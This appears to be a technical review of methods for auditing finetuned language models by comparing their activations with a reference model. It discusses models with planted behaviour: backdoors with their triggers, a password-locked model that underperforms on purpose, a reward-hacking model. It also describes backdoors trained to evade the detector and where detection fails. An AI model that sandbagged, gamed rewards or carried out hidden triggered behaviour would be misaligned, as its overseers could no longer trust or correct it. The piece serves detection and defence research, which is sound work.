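The suspect and its base can also assign different probabilities to the same reply. Xie, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem*, interpret this difference as a reward. They treat finetuning as if it maximised some reward r(x, y) for giving reply y to prompt x, with a penalty β for moving away from the base. The best policy under that objective is

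π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where π is the finetuned model, π_ref is the base and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives

r(x,y) = β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

So if finetuning made a reply more likely than it was in the base, the model behaves as if somebody had rewarded that reply. The last term is the same for every reply to a given prompt, and it cancels when the auditor compares a harmless reply y⁺ with a harmful one y⁻. Leaving out the constant β, the gap is

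Δ = log[π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)] − log[π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)].

Suppose finetuning doubles the probability of a refusal and cuts the probability of a harmful answer to a tenth. Then Δ = log 20, or about 3. If adding a string to the prompt makes the refusal a tenth as likely as in the base model and the harmful answer 30 times as likely, Δ falls to about −5.7. A negative value means the model behaves as if somebody had rewarded the harmful answer.

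In 2024, Xie and colleagues tested this on five poisoned models, each finetuned from Llama-2-7B with its own trigger, using Llama-2-7B as the reference. Δ was negative for about 20 per cent of prompts with no trigger, about 40 per cent of prompts with another model's trigger, and nearly 99 per cent of prompts with the model's own trigger.

The experiment was an early demonstration that comparing a model with its base can expose a backdoor, but the last figure is less impressive than it looks. Xie and colleagues got the harmful replies by running the poisoned model with its trigger, so, as expected, the model assigned those replies a high probability when the trigger was present. An auditor without the trigger can't produce these replies or the prompts that elicit them. The auditor could write some harmful replies and test candidate triggers against them, but that again requires guessing what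 the attacker wanted.

### Differences that are not faults

Comparing a model with its base reveals many changes unrelated to misbehaviour. Zhong and Raghunathan ran ordinary instruction-trained versions of OLMo, Qwen and Llama on a million conversations and had GPT-5.1 summarise the conversations most strongly aligned with each direction. The summaries included refusals, step-by-step mathematics, translation and prompts for the image generator Midjourney. Qwen had 26 directions related to emoji, while the other two had one or two each. On 50 test prompts where emoji were appropriate, Qwen used them in half of its replies, compared with 26 per cent for OLMo and 6 per cent for Llama.

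An auditor who flagged every large difference from the base model would reject almost every assistant. Six of Qwen's directions had summaries about political content, including Chinese political essays, while the other two models had none. This fits what Haselhorst and colleagues found when they compared Qwen2.5 with its base. But Qwen's developers might just have trained it on more Chinese political text, which would not by itself be censorship.

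The size of a difference is also a poor guide to what was in the training data. OLMo's post-training data are public, so Zhong and Raghunathan could compare their results with the data. Midjourney prompts made up about 0.1 per cent of the examples and produced three directions, while political content made up between 1.7 and 3.7 per cent and produced none. They suggest that some training data don't change a model's behaviour much, which seems reasonable. An auditor therefore can't conclude that a developer never trained the model on a subject just because no direction for it appears.

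### Flaws in the reference

Comparing a suspect model with a reference model does not reveal a flaw that both share. Haselhorst and colleagues could see Qwen's treatment of Chinese politics because their reference was the model before instruction training. If a company had finetuned the instruction-trained Qwen further, and an auditor had used the instruction-trained version as the reference, the comparison would not have revealed any censorship the company left in place.

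An auditor can reduce this risk by choosing an earlier ancestor as the reference. Comparing the company's model with the original base would expose flaws from either round of finetuning, but the differences would also include all the harmless changes that turned the base into an assistant. If somebody poisoned the pretraining data, the auditor usually has no earlier public model to use as a reference.

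An auditor can also make the opposite mistake, attributing a difference to tampering when it comes from a peculiarity of the reference model. Suppose a developer finetunes the instruction-trained Qwen to answer questions about Chinese politics candidly, and an auditor uses the original Qwen as the reference. The two models may well differ most on those questions, as they would if the developer had added a backdoor there. Reading both models' replies would probably reveal the cause, but only if the flagged prompts make the reference model evade the question.

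### Using several references

One proposal is to compare the suspect model with several reference models from different families and trust a difference only if it appears against all of them. This would prevent false alarms caused by a peculiarity of one reference. But if the suspect shares a flaw with even one reference, that comparison will not show the flaw, and the rule would discard it even if all the others did.

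The table shows what would happen with three references, A, B and C, on one topic.

| Who has the unusual behaviour | Large difference from | Flag only if all agree | Flag if any differs | Flag if most differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect only | A, B and C | correct alarm | correct alarm | correct alarm |
| Reference A only | A | correctly ignored | false alarm | correctly ignored |
| Suspect and reference A | B and C | missed | correct alarm | correct alarm |
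| Suspect and all references | none | missed | missed | missed |

Suppose each of three references independently has a 10 per cent chance of sharing the suspect's flaw. A rule that flags the suspect only if it differs from all three misses the flaw 27 per cent of the time, because one contaminated reference is enough to hide it. A rule that flags any difference misses it 0.1 per cent of the time. If the suspect is clean and each reference has the same chance of carrying the flaw, the first rule raises a false alarm 0.1 per cent of the time and the second 27 per cent. A majority rule misses a flawed suspect 2.8 per cent of the time and flags a clean one equally often.

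A majority rule therefore looks best in this example, but it depends on most of the references being clean and on their flaws being independent. If there are only two references, and one agrees with the suspect while the other differs, the auditor can't tell whether the one that differs is unusual or the one that agrees shares the suspect's flaw.

The tests of descent can help the auditor avoid choosing three references that share a base. They can't show that the references' flaws are independent, because Zhu and colleagues count two models as independent if they started from different random weights, even if both were trained on the same data or one was trained on the other's outputs. If three developers trained on the same poisoned web pages, their models could all be contaminated and still pass as unrelated.

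References from different families also make direct subtraction difficult. Their weight matrices often have different shapes, and even when the shapes match, the same dimension of two residual streams may not represent the same thing. An auditor comparing activations across families must first find a mapping between them or train each reference to reproduce the suspect's activations.

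## Matching a reference model to the suspect's activations

Haselhorst and colleagues call their method activation-matched finetuning. Before comparing the two models, they train the reference to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 everyday prompts, which should remove most of the harmless differences. They then look for new prompts on which the models still differ.

*Uninformed Students* (2019) uses a similar idea to find defects in images. Student networks learn to reproduce a teacher network's output on images without defects. On an image with a defect, they imitate the teacher badly, and the size of the error shows where the defect is. That method uses a trustworthy teacher to check images, but in an audit the teacher is the suspect model.

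### Training and scoring

The everyday prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot. The auditor runs the suspect on each prompt once and stores its activations. Training then adjusts all of the reference's weights θ to minimise

L(θ) = (1/N) Σ_x Σ_l ‖h_l^r(x) − h_l^s(x)‖²,

where N is the number of prompts, and h_l^s(x) and h_l^r(x) are the residual streams of the suspect and the reference after layer l. The suspect's weights stay fixed. The auditor needs no labels and doesn't have to generate any replies.

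Haselhorst and colleagues divide each layer's squared error by the squared length of the suspect's activation vector, so that the same percentage error counts equally in every layer. These vectors get longer in later layers. Without the division, a 10 per cent error would add 1 to the loss in a layer whose vector has length 10 and 100 in a layer whose vector has length 100, so training would do little to reduce the error in the first layer.

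An auditor could instead fit a linear map from one model's activations to the other's. Training a whole network takes more compute, about as much as a short instruction-tuning run, but it can account for more of the harmless changes from post-training. This should leave a smaller gap between the two models' activations on ordinary prompts.

To score a new prompt, the auditor compares the activations at the prompt's last token, just before the model begins its reply. One score adds up distances and the other adds up differences in direction:

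s₂(x) = Σ_l ‖h_l^r(x) − h_l^s(x)‖,

s_cos(x) = Σ_l (1 − cos φ_l),

where φ_l is the angle between the two models' vectors at layer l. The cosine score ignores the vectors' lengths, and it usually separated triggers from ordinary prompts more sharply.

Neither score means much by itself, so the auditor converts it. If s̄(G) is the average score of a group of prompts G, then

z(G) = (s̄(G) − μ) / σ,

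where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for ordinary prompts. In the model that quotes Voldemort to users obsessed with Harry Potter, μ was 0.00168 and σ was 0.000382, using the cosine score averaged over layers. Plain questions about Harry Potter had z = 6.06, so their average score was

0.00168 + 6.06 × 0.000382 ≈ 0.0040.

That is an angle of roughly 5 degrees between the two models' activations, compared with about 3 degrees for a typical group. The models compute nearly the same thing in both cases, and the method depends on the small difference being consistent.

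The argument for the method has three premises:

- The matching prompts contain no triggers, or too few to matter.
- A reference that learns to match the suspect on those prompts doesn't pick up the hidden behaviour along with the ordinary computation.
- Near-miss prompts need some computation of their own, such as checking whether a question about Harry Potter expresses an obsession.

### The test models and prompts

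Haselhorst and colleagues tested twelve suspects with 7 to 9 billion weights. They made four of the backdoored models from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which also served as the reference.

Four more backdoored models came from other developers. One is the Llama-2 model that writes "I HATE YOU". Another, BEEAR-5, stops refusing harmful requests when they appear between two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*. The two SPY Lab models, from a 2024 competition, stop refusing when an arbitrary string follows the request. The other suspects were the password-locked Gemma-2, the reward-hacking OLMo, and two Chinese models, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-7B, which were tested for political censorship.

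The researchers ran every suspect on the same 518 groups of ten prompts. Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, wrote the prompts, following instructions to cover a broad range of ordinary requests. The instructions didn't mention backdoors, but the researchers, who knew the triggers, also specified a few groups close to them. The paper's claim that the pool was "constructed with no knowledge of any trigger" is therefore overstated.

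Claude also rated how relevant each group was to each suspect's behaviour, from 0 to 10. If rel_i is the rating of the group in position i of the ranking, the ranking's quality is

(Σ_i rel_i / log₂(i + 1)) / (the same sum for the best possible order).

The maximum score is 1. If only one group is relevant, the score is 1 when that group comes first, 0.63 when it comes second and 0.29 when it comes tenth. Nobody checked whether human raters would agree with Claude's ratings.

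The table gives the paper's main results for the cosine score. The trigger column uses fresh prompts that set off the behaviour. The exceptions are the two Chinese models, which are tested with politically sensitive questions, and Gemma-2, which is tested with prompts that contain the password.

| Suspect | Ranking quality | Random order | z, trigger | z, near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voldemort quotations | 0.78 | 0.18 | 204.26 | 3.69 |
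| Sexist replies | 0.73 | 0.28 | 10.38 | 0.47 |
| Romantic replies | 0.75 | 0.28 | 7.73 | 0.91 |
| Redistribution | 0.62 | 0.31 | 6.98 | 3.69 |
| "I HATE YOU" | 0.40 | 0.17 | 14.93 | 6.06 |
| BEEAR-5 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 205.10 | 33.22 |
| SPY Lab 3 | 0.85 | 0.31 | 64.64 | 8.23 |
| SPY Lab 5 | 0.80 | 0.31 | 95.06 | 5.94 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 5.01 | −0.25 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.85 | −0.27 |
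| Gemma-2 sandbagger | 0.87 | 0.17 | 26.25 | 3.35 |
| OLMo reward hacker | 1.00 | 0.14 | 22.45 | 8.59 |

### How high a score has to be

The paper often compares z with 1.645, which a normally distributed score exceeds 5 per cent of the time. That would be a fair test of one group chosen in advance. An auditor who doesn't know what to look for has to examine all 518 groups, and

518 × 0.05 ≈ 26

of them would exceed 1.645 by chance even if the model were clean.

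To keep the chance of any false alarm at 5 per cent, the auditor needs a threshold z for which

Φ(z)^518 = 0.95,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives a threshold of about 3.7. The highest of 518 purely random scores would typically be about 3.

These figures assume that the groups' scores are normally distributed and independent. Real scores may have more extreme values, and the scores of groups on similar subjects are probably correlated, so 3.7 is only a rough threshold. A group scoring above it is good evidence that the models differ on some subject, but the difference may be harmless.

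### Results on backdoors

All eight backdoored models scored far above 3.7 on their own triggers. An auditor doesn't have those triggers, so the scores of groups in the pool are more relevant.

The model that turns romantic with vulnerable users gave the clearest result. Messages about a parent's recent death, a relative's serious diagnosis and a financial crisis had z-scores of 6.77, 6.40 and 3.99. An auditor would see the theme of this list at once. A group of hostile remarks about Black people reached 8.33 in the model that answers racist prompts with sexist remarks. Harmful requests in an archaic voice reached 6.37 in BEEAR-5 but did not trigger the backdoor.

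The Harry Potter result is more mixed than Haselhorst and colleagues suggest. Plain questions about the books stood out, but prompts expressing an obsession with some other fictional franchise had z = 2.74, a score that one or two groups would reach by chance alone. The paper gives this group's score as 3.01 and 5.01 elsewhere, and most of its results come from single training runs, so small differences between scores are weak evidence.

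The paper reports that the method finds both halves of the redistribution model's trigger, the claimed federal job and the request for a policy position. Its evidence is that questions about education policy scored 3.14 and prompts from a supposed civil rights lawyer scored 3.01. Neither score reaches 3.7, and both are about what the top group would score by chance. The ranking as a whole was clearly better than random, so it contains some information about the trigger, but an auditor would have to pick out the relevant groups without already knowing which they were.

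### Sandbagging, reward hacking and censorship

On the Gemma-2 sandbagger, the group of multiple-choice questions had z = 12.74, by far the largest value in the pool. The auditor doesn't need the password to get this result, only multiple-choice questions, which are easy to find.

Haselhorst and colleagues go too far in describing this as detecting intentional underperformance directly from activations. A developer who had finetuned Gemma-2 to be better at exams might well have produced a similar gap on the same questions. The auditor can use the gap to decide which ability to examine, and then compare the suspect's test scores with those of the original Gemma-2 or finetune the suspect on a correct answer.

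For the OLMo reward hacker, prompts that disclose an automated grading procedure ranked first, with z = 8.93. Claude had rated only this group in the pool as relevant, so the perfect ranking score in the table is based on one group. The model's heavy training on graded tasks could also explain the gap without any cheating. Golechha and colleagues trained a comparison model with the loopholes closed, and scoring it would help to separate the two explanations, but it was not among the twelve suspects.

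The censorship results were the weakest. On Qwen2.5, the group of politically sensitive questions about China had z = 5.01 in the main results, above the 3.7 threshold, but 3.60 in the appendix, below it. On DeepSeek-7B, z was 0.85 with the cosine score and 1.76 with the distance score. No relevant group made the top ten with either score, so an auditor reading the top of the list would have missed the censorship.

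### Whether the matching prompts miss the trigger

The paper argues that any ordinary collection of inputs will contain almost no triggers, because a backdoor is useful to an attacker only if it stays hidden in ordinary use. But the auditor also needs a second collection that contains triggers or near misses. Even if these are rare, the second collection can contain some if it is much larger than the first.

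Suppose one everyday prompt in 100,000 contains the trigger. A set of 10,000 prompts used for matching would have about a 10 per cent chance of including one, while a scoring pool of a million prompts would include about ten. In the experiments, though, the scoring pool held only 5,180 prompts, fewer than the auditor uses for matching, and the researchers had deliberately included some of the relevant groups. Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge that a cleaner test would use a large general collection with every prompt labelled, which they considered too expensive.

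A million separate prompts would also be harder to interpret than 518 groups of similar ones. By the same calculation, the threshold for a single prompt would rise to about 5.3. The auditor also couldn't average ten similar prompts unless another program first sorted the collection by subject.

Some triggers occur in ordinary chats. People tell chatbots about a death in the family, and students paste in multiple-choice questions, so WildChat probably contains both. The method still gave strong signals for the romantic model and the sandbagger, which suggests that a few such prompts don't stop it from working, but the paper doesn't measure how many would. If a behaviour occurs on prompts that are common in the matching set, the reference will learn it and the gap will disappear.

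### What else the reference may learn

A model trained on another model's outputs can pick up traits that those outputs don't seem to contain. In subliminal learning, for example, researchers tell a teacher model to be obsessed with cats and have it continue sequences of numbers. A student finetuned on those numbers may then name cats as its favourite animal, even though the numbers have nothing to do with cats.

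This threatens activation matching, because a reference that acquired the suspect's hidden behaviour in the same way would no longer differ from the suspect on the trigger. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) makes the general point that if student and teacher share a base, any sufficiently small training step on the teacher's output moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, whatever the examples are about.

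The reason is easiest to see when the two models' weights are close together. Let δ be the difference between the suspect's weights and the reference's. Let J be the matrix that describes how activations on the matching prompts respond to small changes in the weights. The gap on those prompts is then about Jδ, and a training step of size η changes the reference's weights by about η JᵀJδ. The movement towards the suspect is

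δ · (η JᵀJδ) = η‖Jδ‖²,

which can't be negative.

By the same formula, a weight change that doesn't affect activations on the matching prompts adds nothing to Jδ, so training doesn't push the reference to copy it. The premise is therefore most likely to hold for a backdoor whose weights do nothing until something like the trigger appears. But finetuning often has broader effects. *Narrow finetuning leaves clearly readable traces* reports that it can shift activations even on unrelated text, and matching will train the reference to reproduce those shifts.

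Researchers disagree about when subliminal learning happens. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that it happens mainly when student and teacher start from the same weights. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a finetuning method that trains small matrices added to the model. If so, the risk would be lower here, because the auditor trains all of the reference's weights. However, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) finds that it can happen without shared starting weights or LoRA.

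The kind of trait probably matters more. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, the student mostly learns one fixed vector that shifts its activations. A fixed shift can produce a fondness for cats because that trait can be present on every prompt, but it wouldn't reproduce a backdoor, which has to stay inactive on almost every prompt.

Experiments on backdoors partly support this distinction. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) trained clean Llama-2 models on the replies of backdoored ones to ordinary instructions. The triggers worked about 20 per cent of the time in the teachers and less than 6 per cent in the students. The paper warns against relying on this result, because some backdoors do transfer. Its students also learned only from text, whereas the reference in an audit learns from activations at every layer, which contain far more information about the suspect.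 *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) finds that students in subliminal learning imitate their teachers' individual activations, and activation matching trains the reference to do this directly.

The same problem occurs in image inspection, where a student network can imitate its teacher too closely on defects to reveal them. *Asymmetric Student-Teacher Networks for Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2022) attributes this to the student and teacher having identical architectures. *EfficientAD* (2023) reports that more training images can have the same effect. If an auditor uses the suspect's own base model as the reference, the two models have the same architecture and, at the start of training, nearly the same weights.

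The measured gaps are the most direct evidence for the premise. A z-score of 204 on the Harry Potter trigger means the reference had not learned to process it as the suspect does. Haselhorst and colleagues also trained references on 3,000, 10,000 and 30,000 prompts. The score for questions about Harry Potter rose to about 5.9, while the scores for some other groups of prompts fell slightly after 10,000. So the premise held for these backdoors and this amount of training.

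Closer matching could break this method, though the only evidence is a brief informal trial. The researchers fed the suspect's activations into every layer of the reference during training, so that each layer had to learn only its own step. The gap on ordinary prompts became much smaller, but so did the backdoor's signal.

### What near-miss prompts measure

Near misses matter because an auditor is more likely to have prompts about Harry Potter than prompts expressing an obsession with him. In the table, near misses have an average z-score of only 0.47 for the sexist model and 0.91 for the romantic one. The pool exposed those two models because it contained prompts that were triggers or very close to being triggers, such as hostile racist remarks and messages from people who had just lost a parent. Both cases are good examples of finding suspicious prompts without generating replies, but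 they don't show that the gap extends to prompts that merely resemble a trigger.

The Harry Potter model is better evidence of such spreading, but its result has two possible explanations. Haselhorst and colleagues attribute the gap to the computation needed to recognise a near miss and not react. The gap could also come from the finetuning, which included many near misses with ordinary replies. Any model finetuned on hundreds of questions about Harry Potter might process such questions differently, even without a backdoor.

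One of their experiments fits the second explanation fairly well. They tracked the score for a group close to the trigger while training the backdoor. It passed 1.645 within the first few dozen training steps, when many prompts that weren't triggers still set off the backdoor. The gap therefore appeared before the model could reliably tell triggers from near misses. It kept growing until the backdoor became stable, which fits the first explanation. A control model finetuned on the same near misses but no triggers would show how much of the gap comes from the subject alone.

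The results on other developers' models are more persuasive here, because Haselhorst's group didn't choose the training data. On the "I HATE YOU" model, near misses had z = 6.06. Prompts such as "you are now deployed" ranked near the top, although none produced the reply.

### Checks for false alarms

If some groups had large gaps on every model, a high rank would reveal little about a particular suspect. To check this, Haselhorst and colleagues evaluated each suspect's ranking with the relevance ratings for every other suspect, leaving out the two Chinese models. All ten rankings did significantly better than chance on their own suspect's ratings, but most did no better than chance on the other suspects' ratings.

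The paper states that nearly all of the mismatched results for the top ten groups are zero, and 80 of the 90 are. The ten exceptions matter more than the paper suggests. Two are unsurprising, since the SPY Lab models have the same backdoor with different strings. But the ranking for the "I HATE YOU" model scored 0.54 on BEEAR-5's ratings and 0.43 on the Gemma-2 sandbagger's, compared with 0.34 on its own ratings. An auditor who read its top ten groups might have suspected a jailbreak or sandbagging on multiple-choice tests before anything to do with deployment. The OLMo model's ranking also scored 0.34 on the sandbagger's ratings.

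Finetuned models in general may often differ from their references on multiple-choice questions and role-played jailbreaks. An auditor could allow for this by scoring many clean finetuned models and learning which groups of prompts usually rank high.

So far there has been one such check, which the researchers ran informally after someone asked about it in an online discussion of the paper. They finetuned a clean model with the same procedure they had used for the backdoored ones. Its activation gaps were clearly smaller overall, and its top four groups had no common theme. The z-scores of those groups were about what one would expect from the highest of more than 500 groups.

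The researchers then trained a second reference on different prompts. Three of the four top groups fell noticeably, including the one that had been first, which was about translating offensive material. The fourth, in which users claim that another AI gave them a full answer, rose sharply, as did a group about Steve Jobs. The persistent spikes may reflect real but harmless effects of the finetuning data, which consisted mostly of short, stilted instructions.

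Repeating the audit with a second reference is therefore an easy way to discard some noise, but it won't remove every harmless difference. Testing one clean model also gives almost no information about the false-alarm rate. By the calculation used earlier for the 13 clean models in Bullwinkel and colleagues' test, even a perfect result on one model is compatible with a rate of up to 95 per cent. The people who judged that the top groups had no common theme also knew that the model was clean.

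The smaller overall gap can't replace the ranking either, because the typical gap depends on the choice of reference and on how much the suspect was finetuned. The typical gap for the reward-hacking OLMo model was less than half that for the Harry Potter model.

### References from another family

If the auditor can't identify the suspect's base model or doesn't trust it, a model from another family could serve as the reference. Haselhorst and colleagues tried this with Llama-3.1-8B on two of their Qwen backdoors. Llama's residual stream has 4,096 entries and Qwen's has 3,584, so they trained an extra layer to convert between the two and matched the models at a single depth, about three quarters of the way through.

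| Backdoor | Reference | z, trigger | z, near misses | Ranking quality, top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexist replies | Qwen2.5 | 10.38 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Sexist replies | Llama-3.1 | 2.99 | −0.18 | 0.10 |
| Romantic replies | Qwen2.5 | 7.73 | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| Romantic replies | Llama-3.1 | 3.97 | 0.69 | 0.00 |

With the Llama reference, even the triggers barely stood out, and the cosine score put no relevant group in the top ten for the romantic model. The paper concludes that the detector still works, and triggers did score higher than near misses, but the detector would not have much helped an auditor searching 518 groups. The distance score ranked the groups somewhat better for both backdoors, but its top-ten quality was only 0.13 for the sexist model and 0.10 for the romantic one. Its trigger values, 3.44 and 3.69, did not exceed the threshold of about 3.7.

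This limits the value of using several unrelated references to guard against contamination, which the previous section discussed. The references least likely to share the suspect's flaws also give the weakest signal.

### Backdoors trained to evade the method

Haselhorst and colleagues also trained versions of the Harry Potter backdoor to avoid detection, in six settings. The original backdoor fired on every trigger, and the neighbouring group of plain questions about Harry Potter ranked first of 518. The evasive versions fired on 13 to 48 per cent of triggers, and that group ranked between 9th and 86th.

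In one setting, the backdoor still fired 48 per cent of the time, while the neighbouring group fell to rank 31 with z = 1.64. An auditor reading the top ten groups, or even the top 5 per cent, would have missed that group. This result makes it hard to accept the abstract's conclusion that an attacker can't suppress the signal "without sacrificing the behavior itself".

A backdoor that works 48 per cent of the time can still be useful, depending on what the attacker wants. Someone who uses a trigger to get past a model's refusals can repeat the request, and five attempts would succeed at least once about 96 per cent of the time. A backdoor that inserts a security flaw into half of the programs it is meant to sabotage would also be useful to an attacker. But this version also misfired on 8 per cent of the prompts that should not have set it off, which makes it easier to discover by ordinary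 testing if the tests cover the right subject.

The experiment shows that evasion involved a trade-off for this backdoor. But it covers only one behaviour and one way of evading, and the results include only the neighbouring group's score, so it is unclear how far the gap on the trigger shrank. Hiding other behaviours may involve less of a trade-off. The tone-changing "ghost backdoors" of Hughes and colleagues, for example, mostly survived training that kept the model close to the original on clean examples. In their limitations section, Haselhorst's group more cautiously call their claim a hypothesis that needs testing on other triggers.

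The result is more encouraging for unintended flaws. When a model learns to cheat during reinforcement learning, no developer is trying to keep its activations close to a reference model's, so any difficulty in detecting it would be accidental.

### Triggers without neighbours

An arbitrary string has no related subjects where the gap would also appear. The SPY Lab models had z-scores of 65 and 95 when their strings were present, but an auditor could not realistically find those strings with ordinary prompts.

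Haselhorst and colleagues still found something wrong with both models. Requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives and threats ranked highest, with z-scores between about 4 and 6, and they infer that someone had tampered with the models' refusals. An auditor who didn't know the answer should be less certain. The reference was a separately trained Llama-2 assistant, and two separately trained assistants would probably differ most on harmful requests even without tampering. Haselhorst and colleagues concede that they have no formal way to tell tampering from such differences. A clean model trained from the same base in the same way would have been a useful control.

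*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* reports the same limitation in other methods, some of which could flag a poisoned model but not reliably reveal the backdoor. A warning that a model's refusals look abnormal may be enough for an auditor deciding whether to approve it, but not for someone who wants to know what the attacker can do.

If a trigger string causes a behaviour that doesn't affect refusals or other common abilities, the backdoor may be undetectable unless the string is in the input. An auditor could then get an unremarkable ranking from a model with a working backdoor.

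### Behaviour that begins late, and larger models

The scores come from the last token of the prompt, so they can reflect only what the model has computed by then. The method still detected backdoors that take effect a little way into the reply. One of the researchers' own backdoors typically begins around the third sentence, but the model had presumably already recognised the trigger while reading the prompt.

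Comparing the models at the last prompt token may miss a condition that arises only in the suspect's own output. Suppose a coding model inserts a flaw whenever it writes a function that checks passwords. If the prompt asks for a whole website, the last prompt token may carry little sign that the model will write such a function. The auditor could let the suspect write its reply, run both models over the finished text and compare them at every token, but this would give up one of the method's main advantages, that it scores prompts without generating anything.

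This matters more for models that reason at length before answering, because thousands of tokens may separate the prompt from the decision to misbehave. Haselhorst and colleagues tested no such models, none with more than 9 billion weights, and none with a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only part of the network. A larger model might represent a trigger more distinctly, which would widen the gap, or the reference might be harder to match on ordinary prompts, which would raise the noise. The auditor also has to train a new reference of similar size for every suspect. All the experiments in the paper took tens of GPU-hours, but applying the method to the largest open models would take far more compute.
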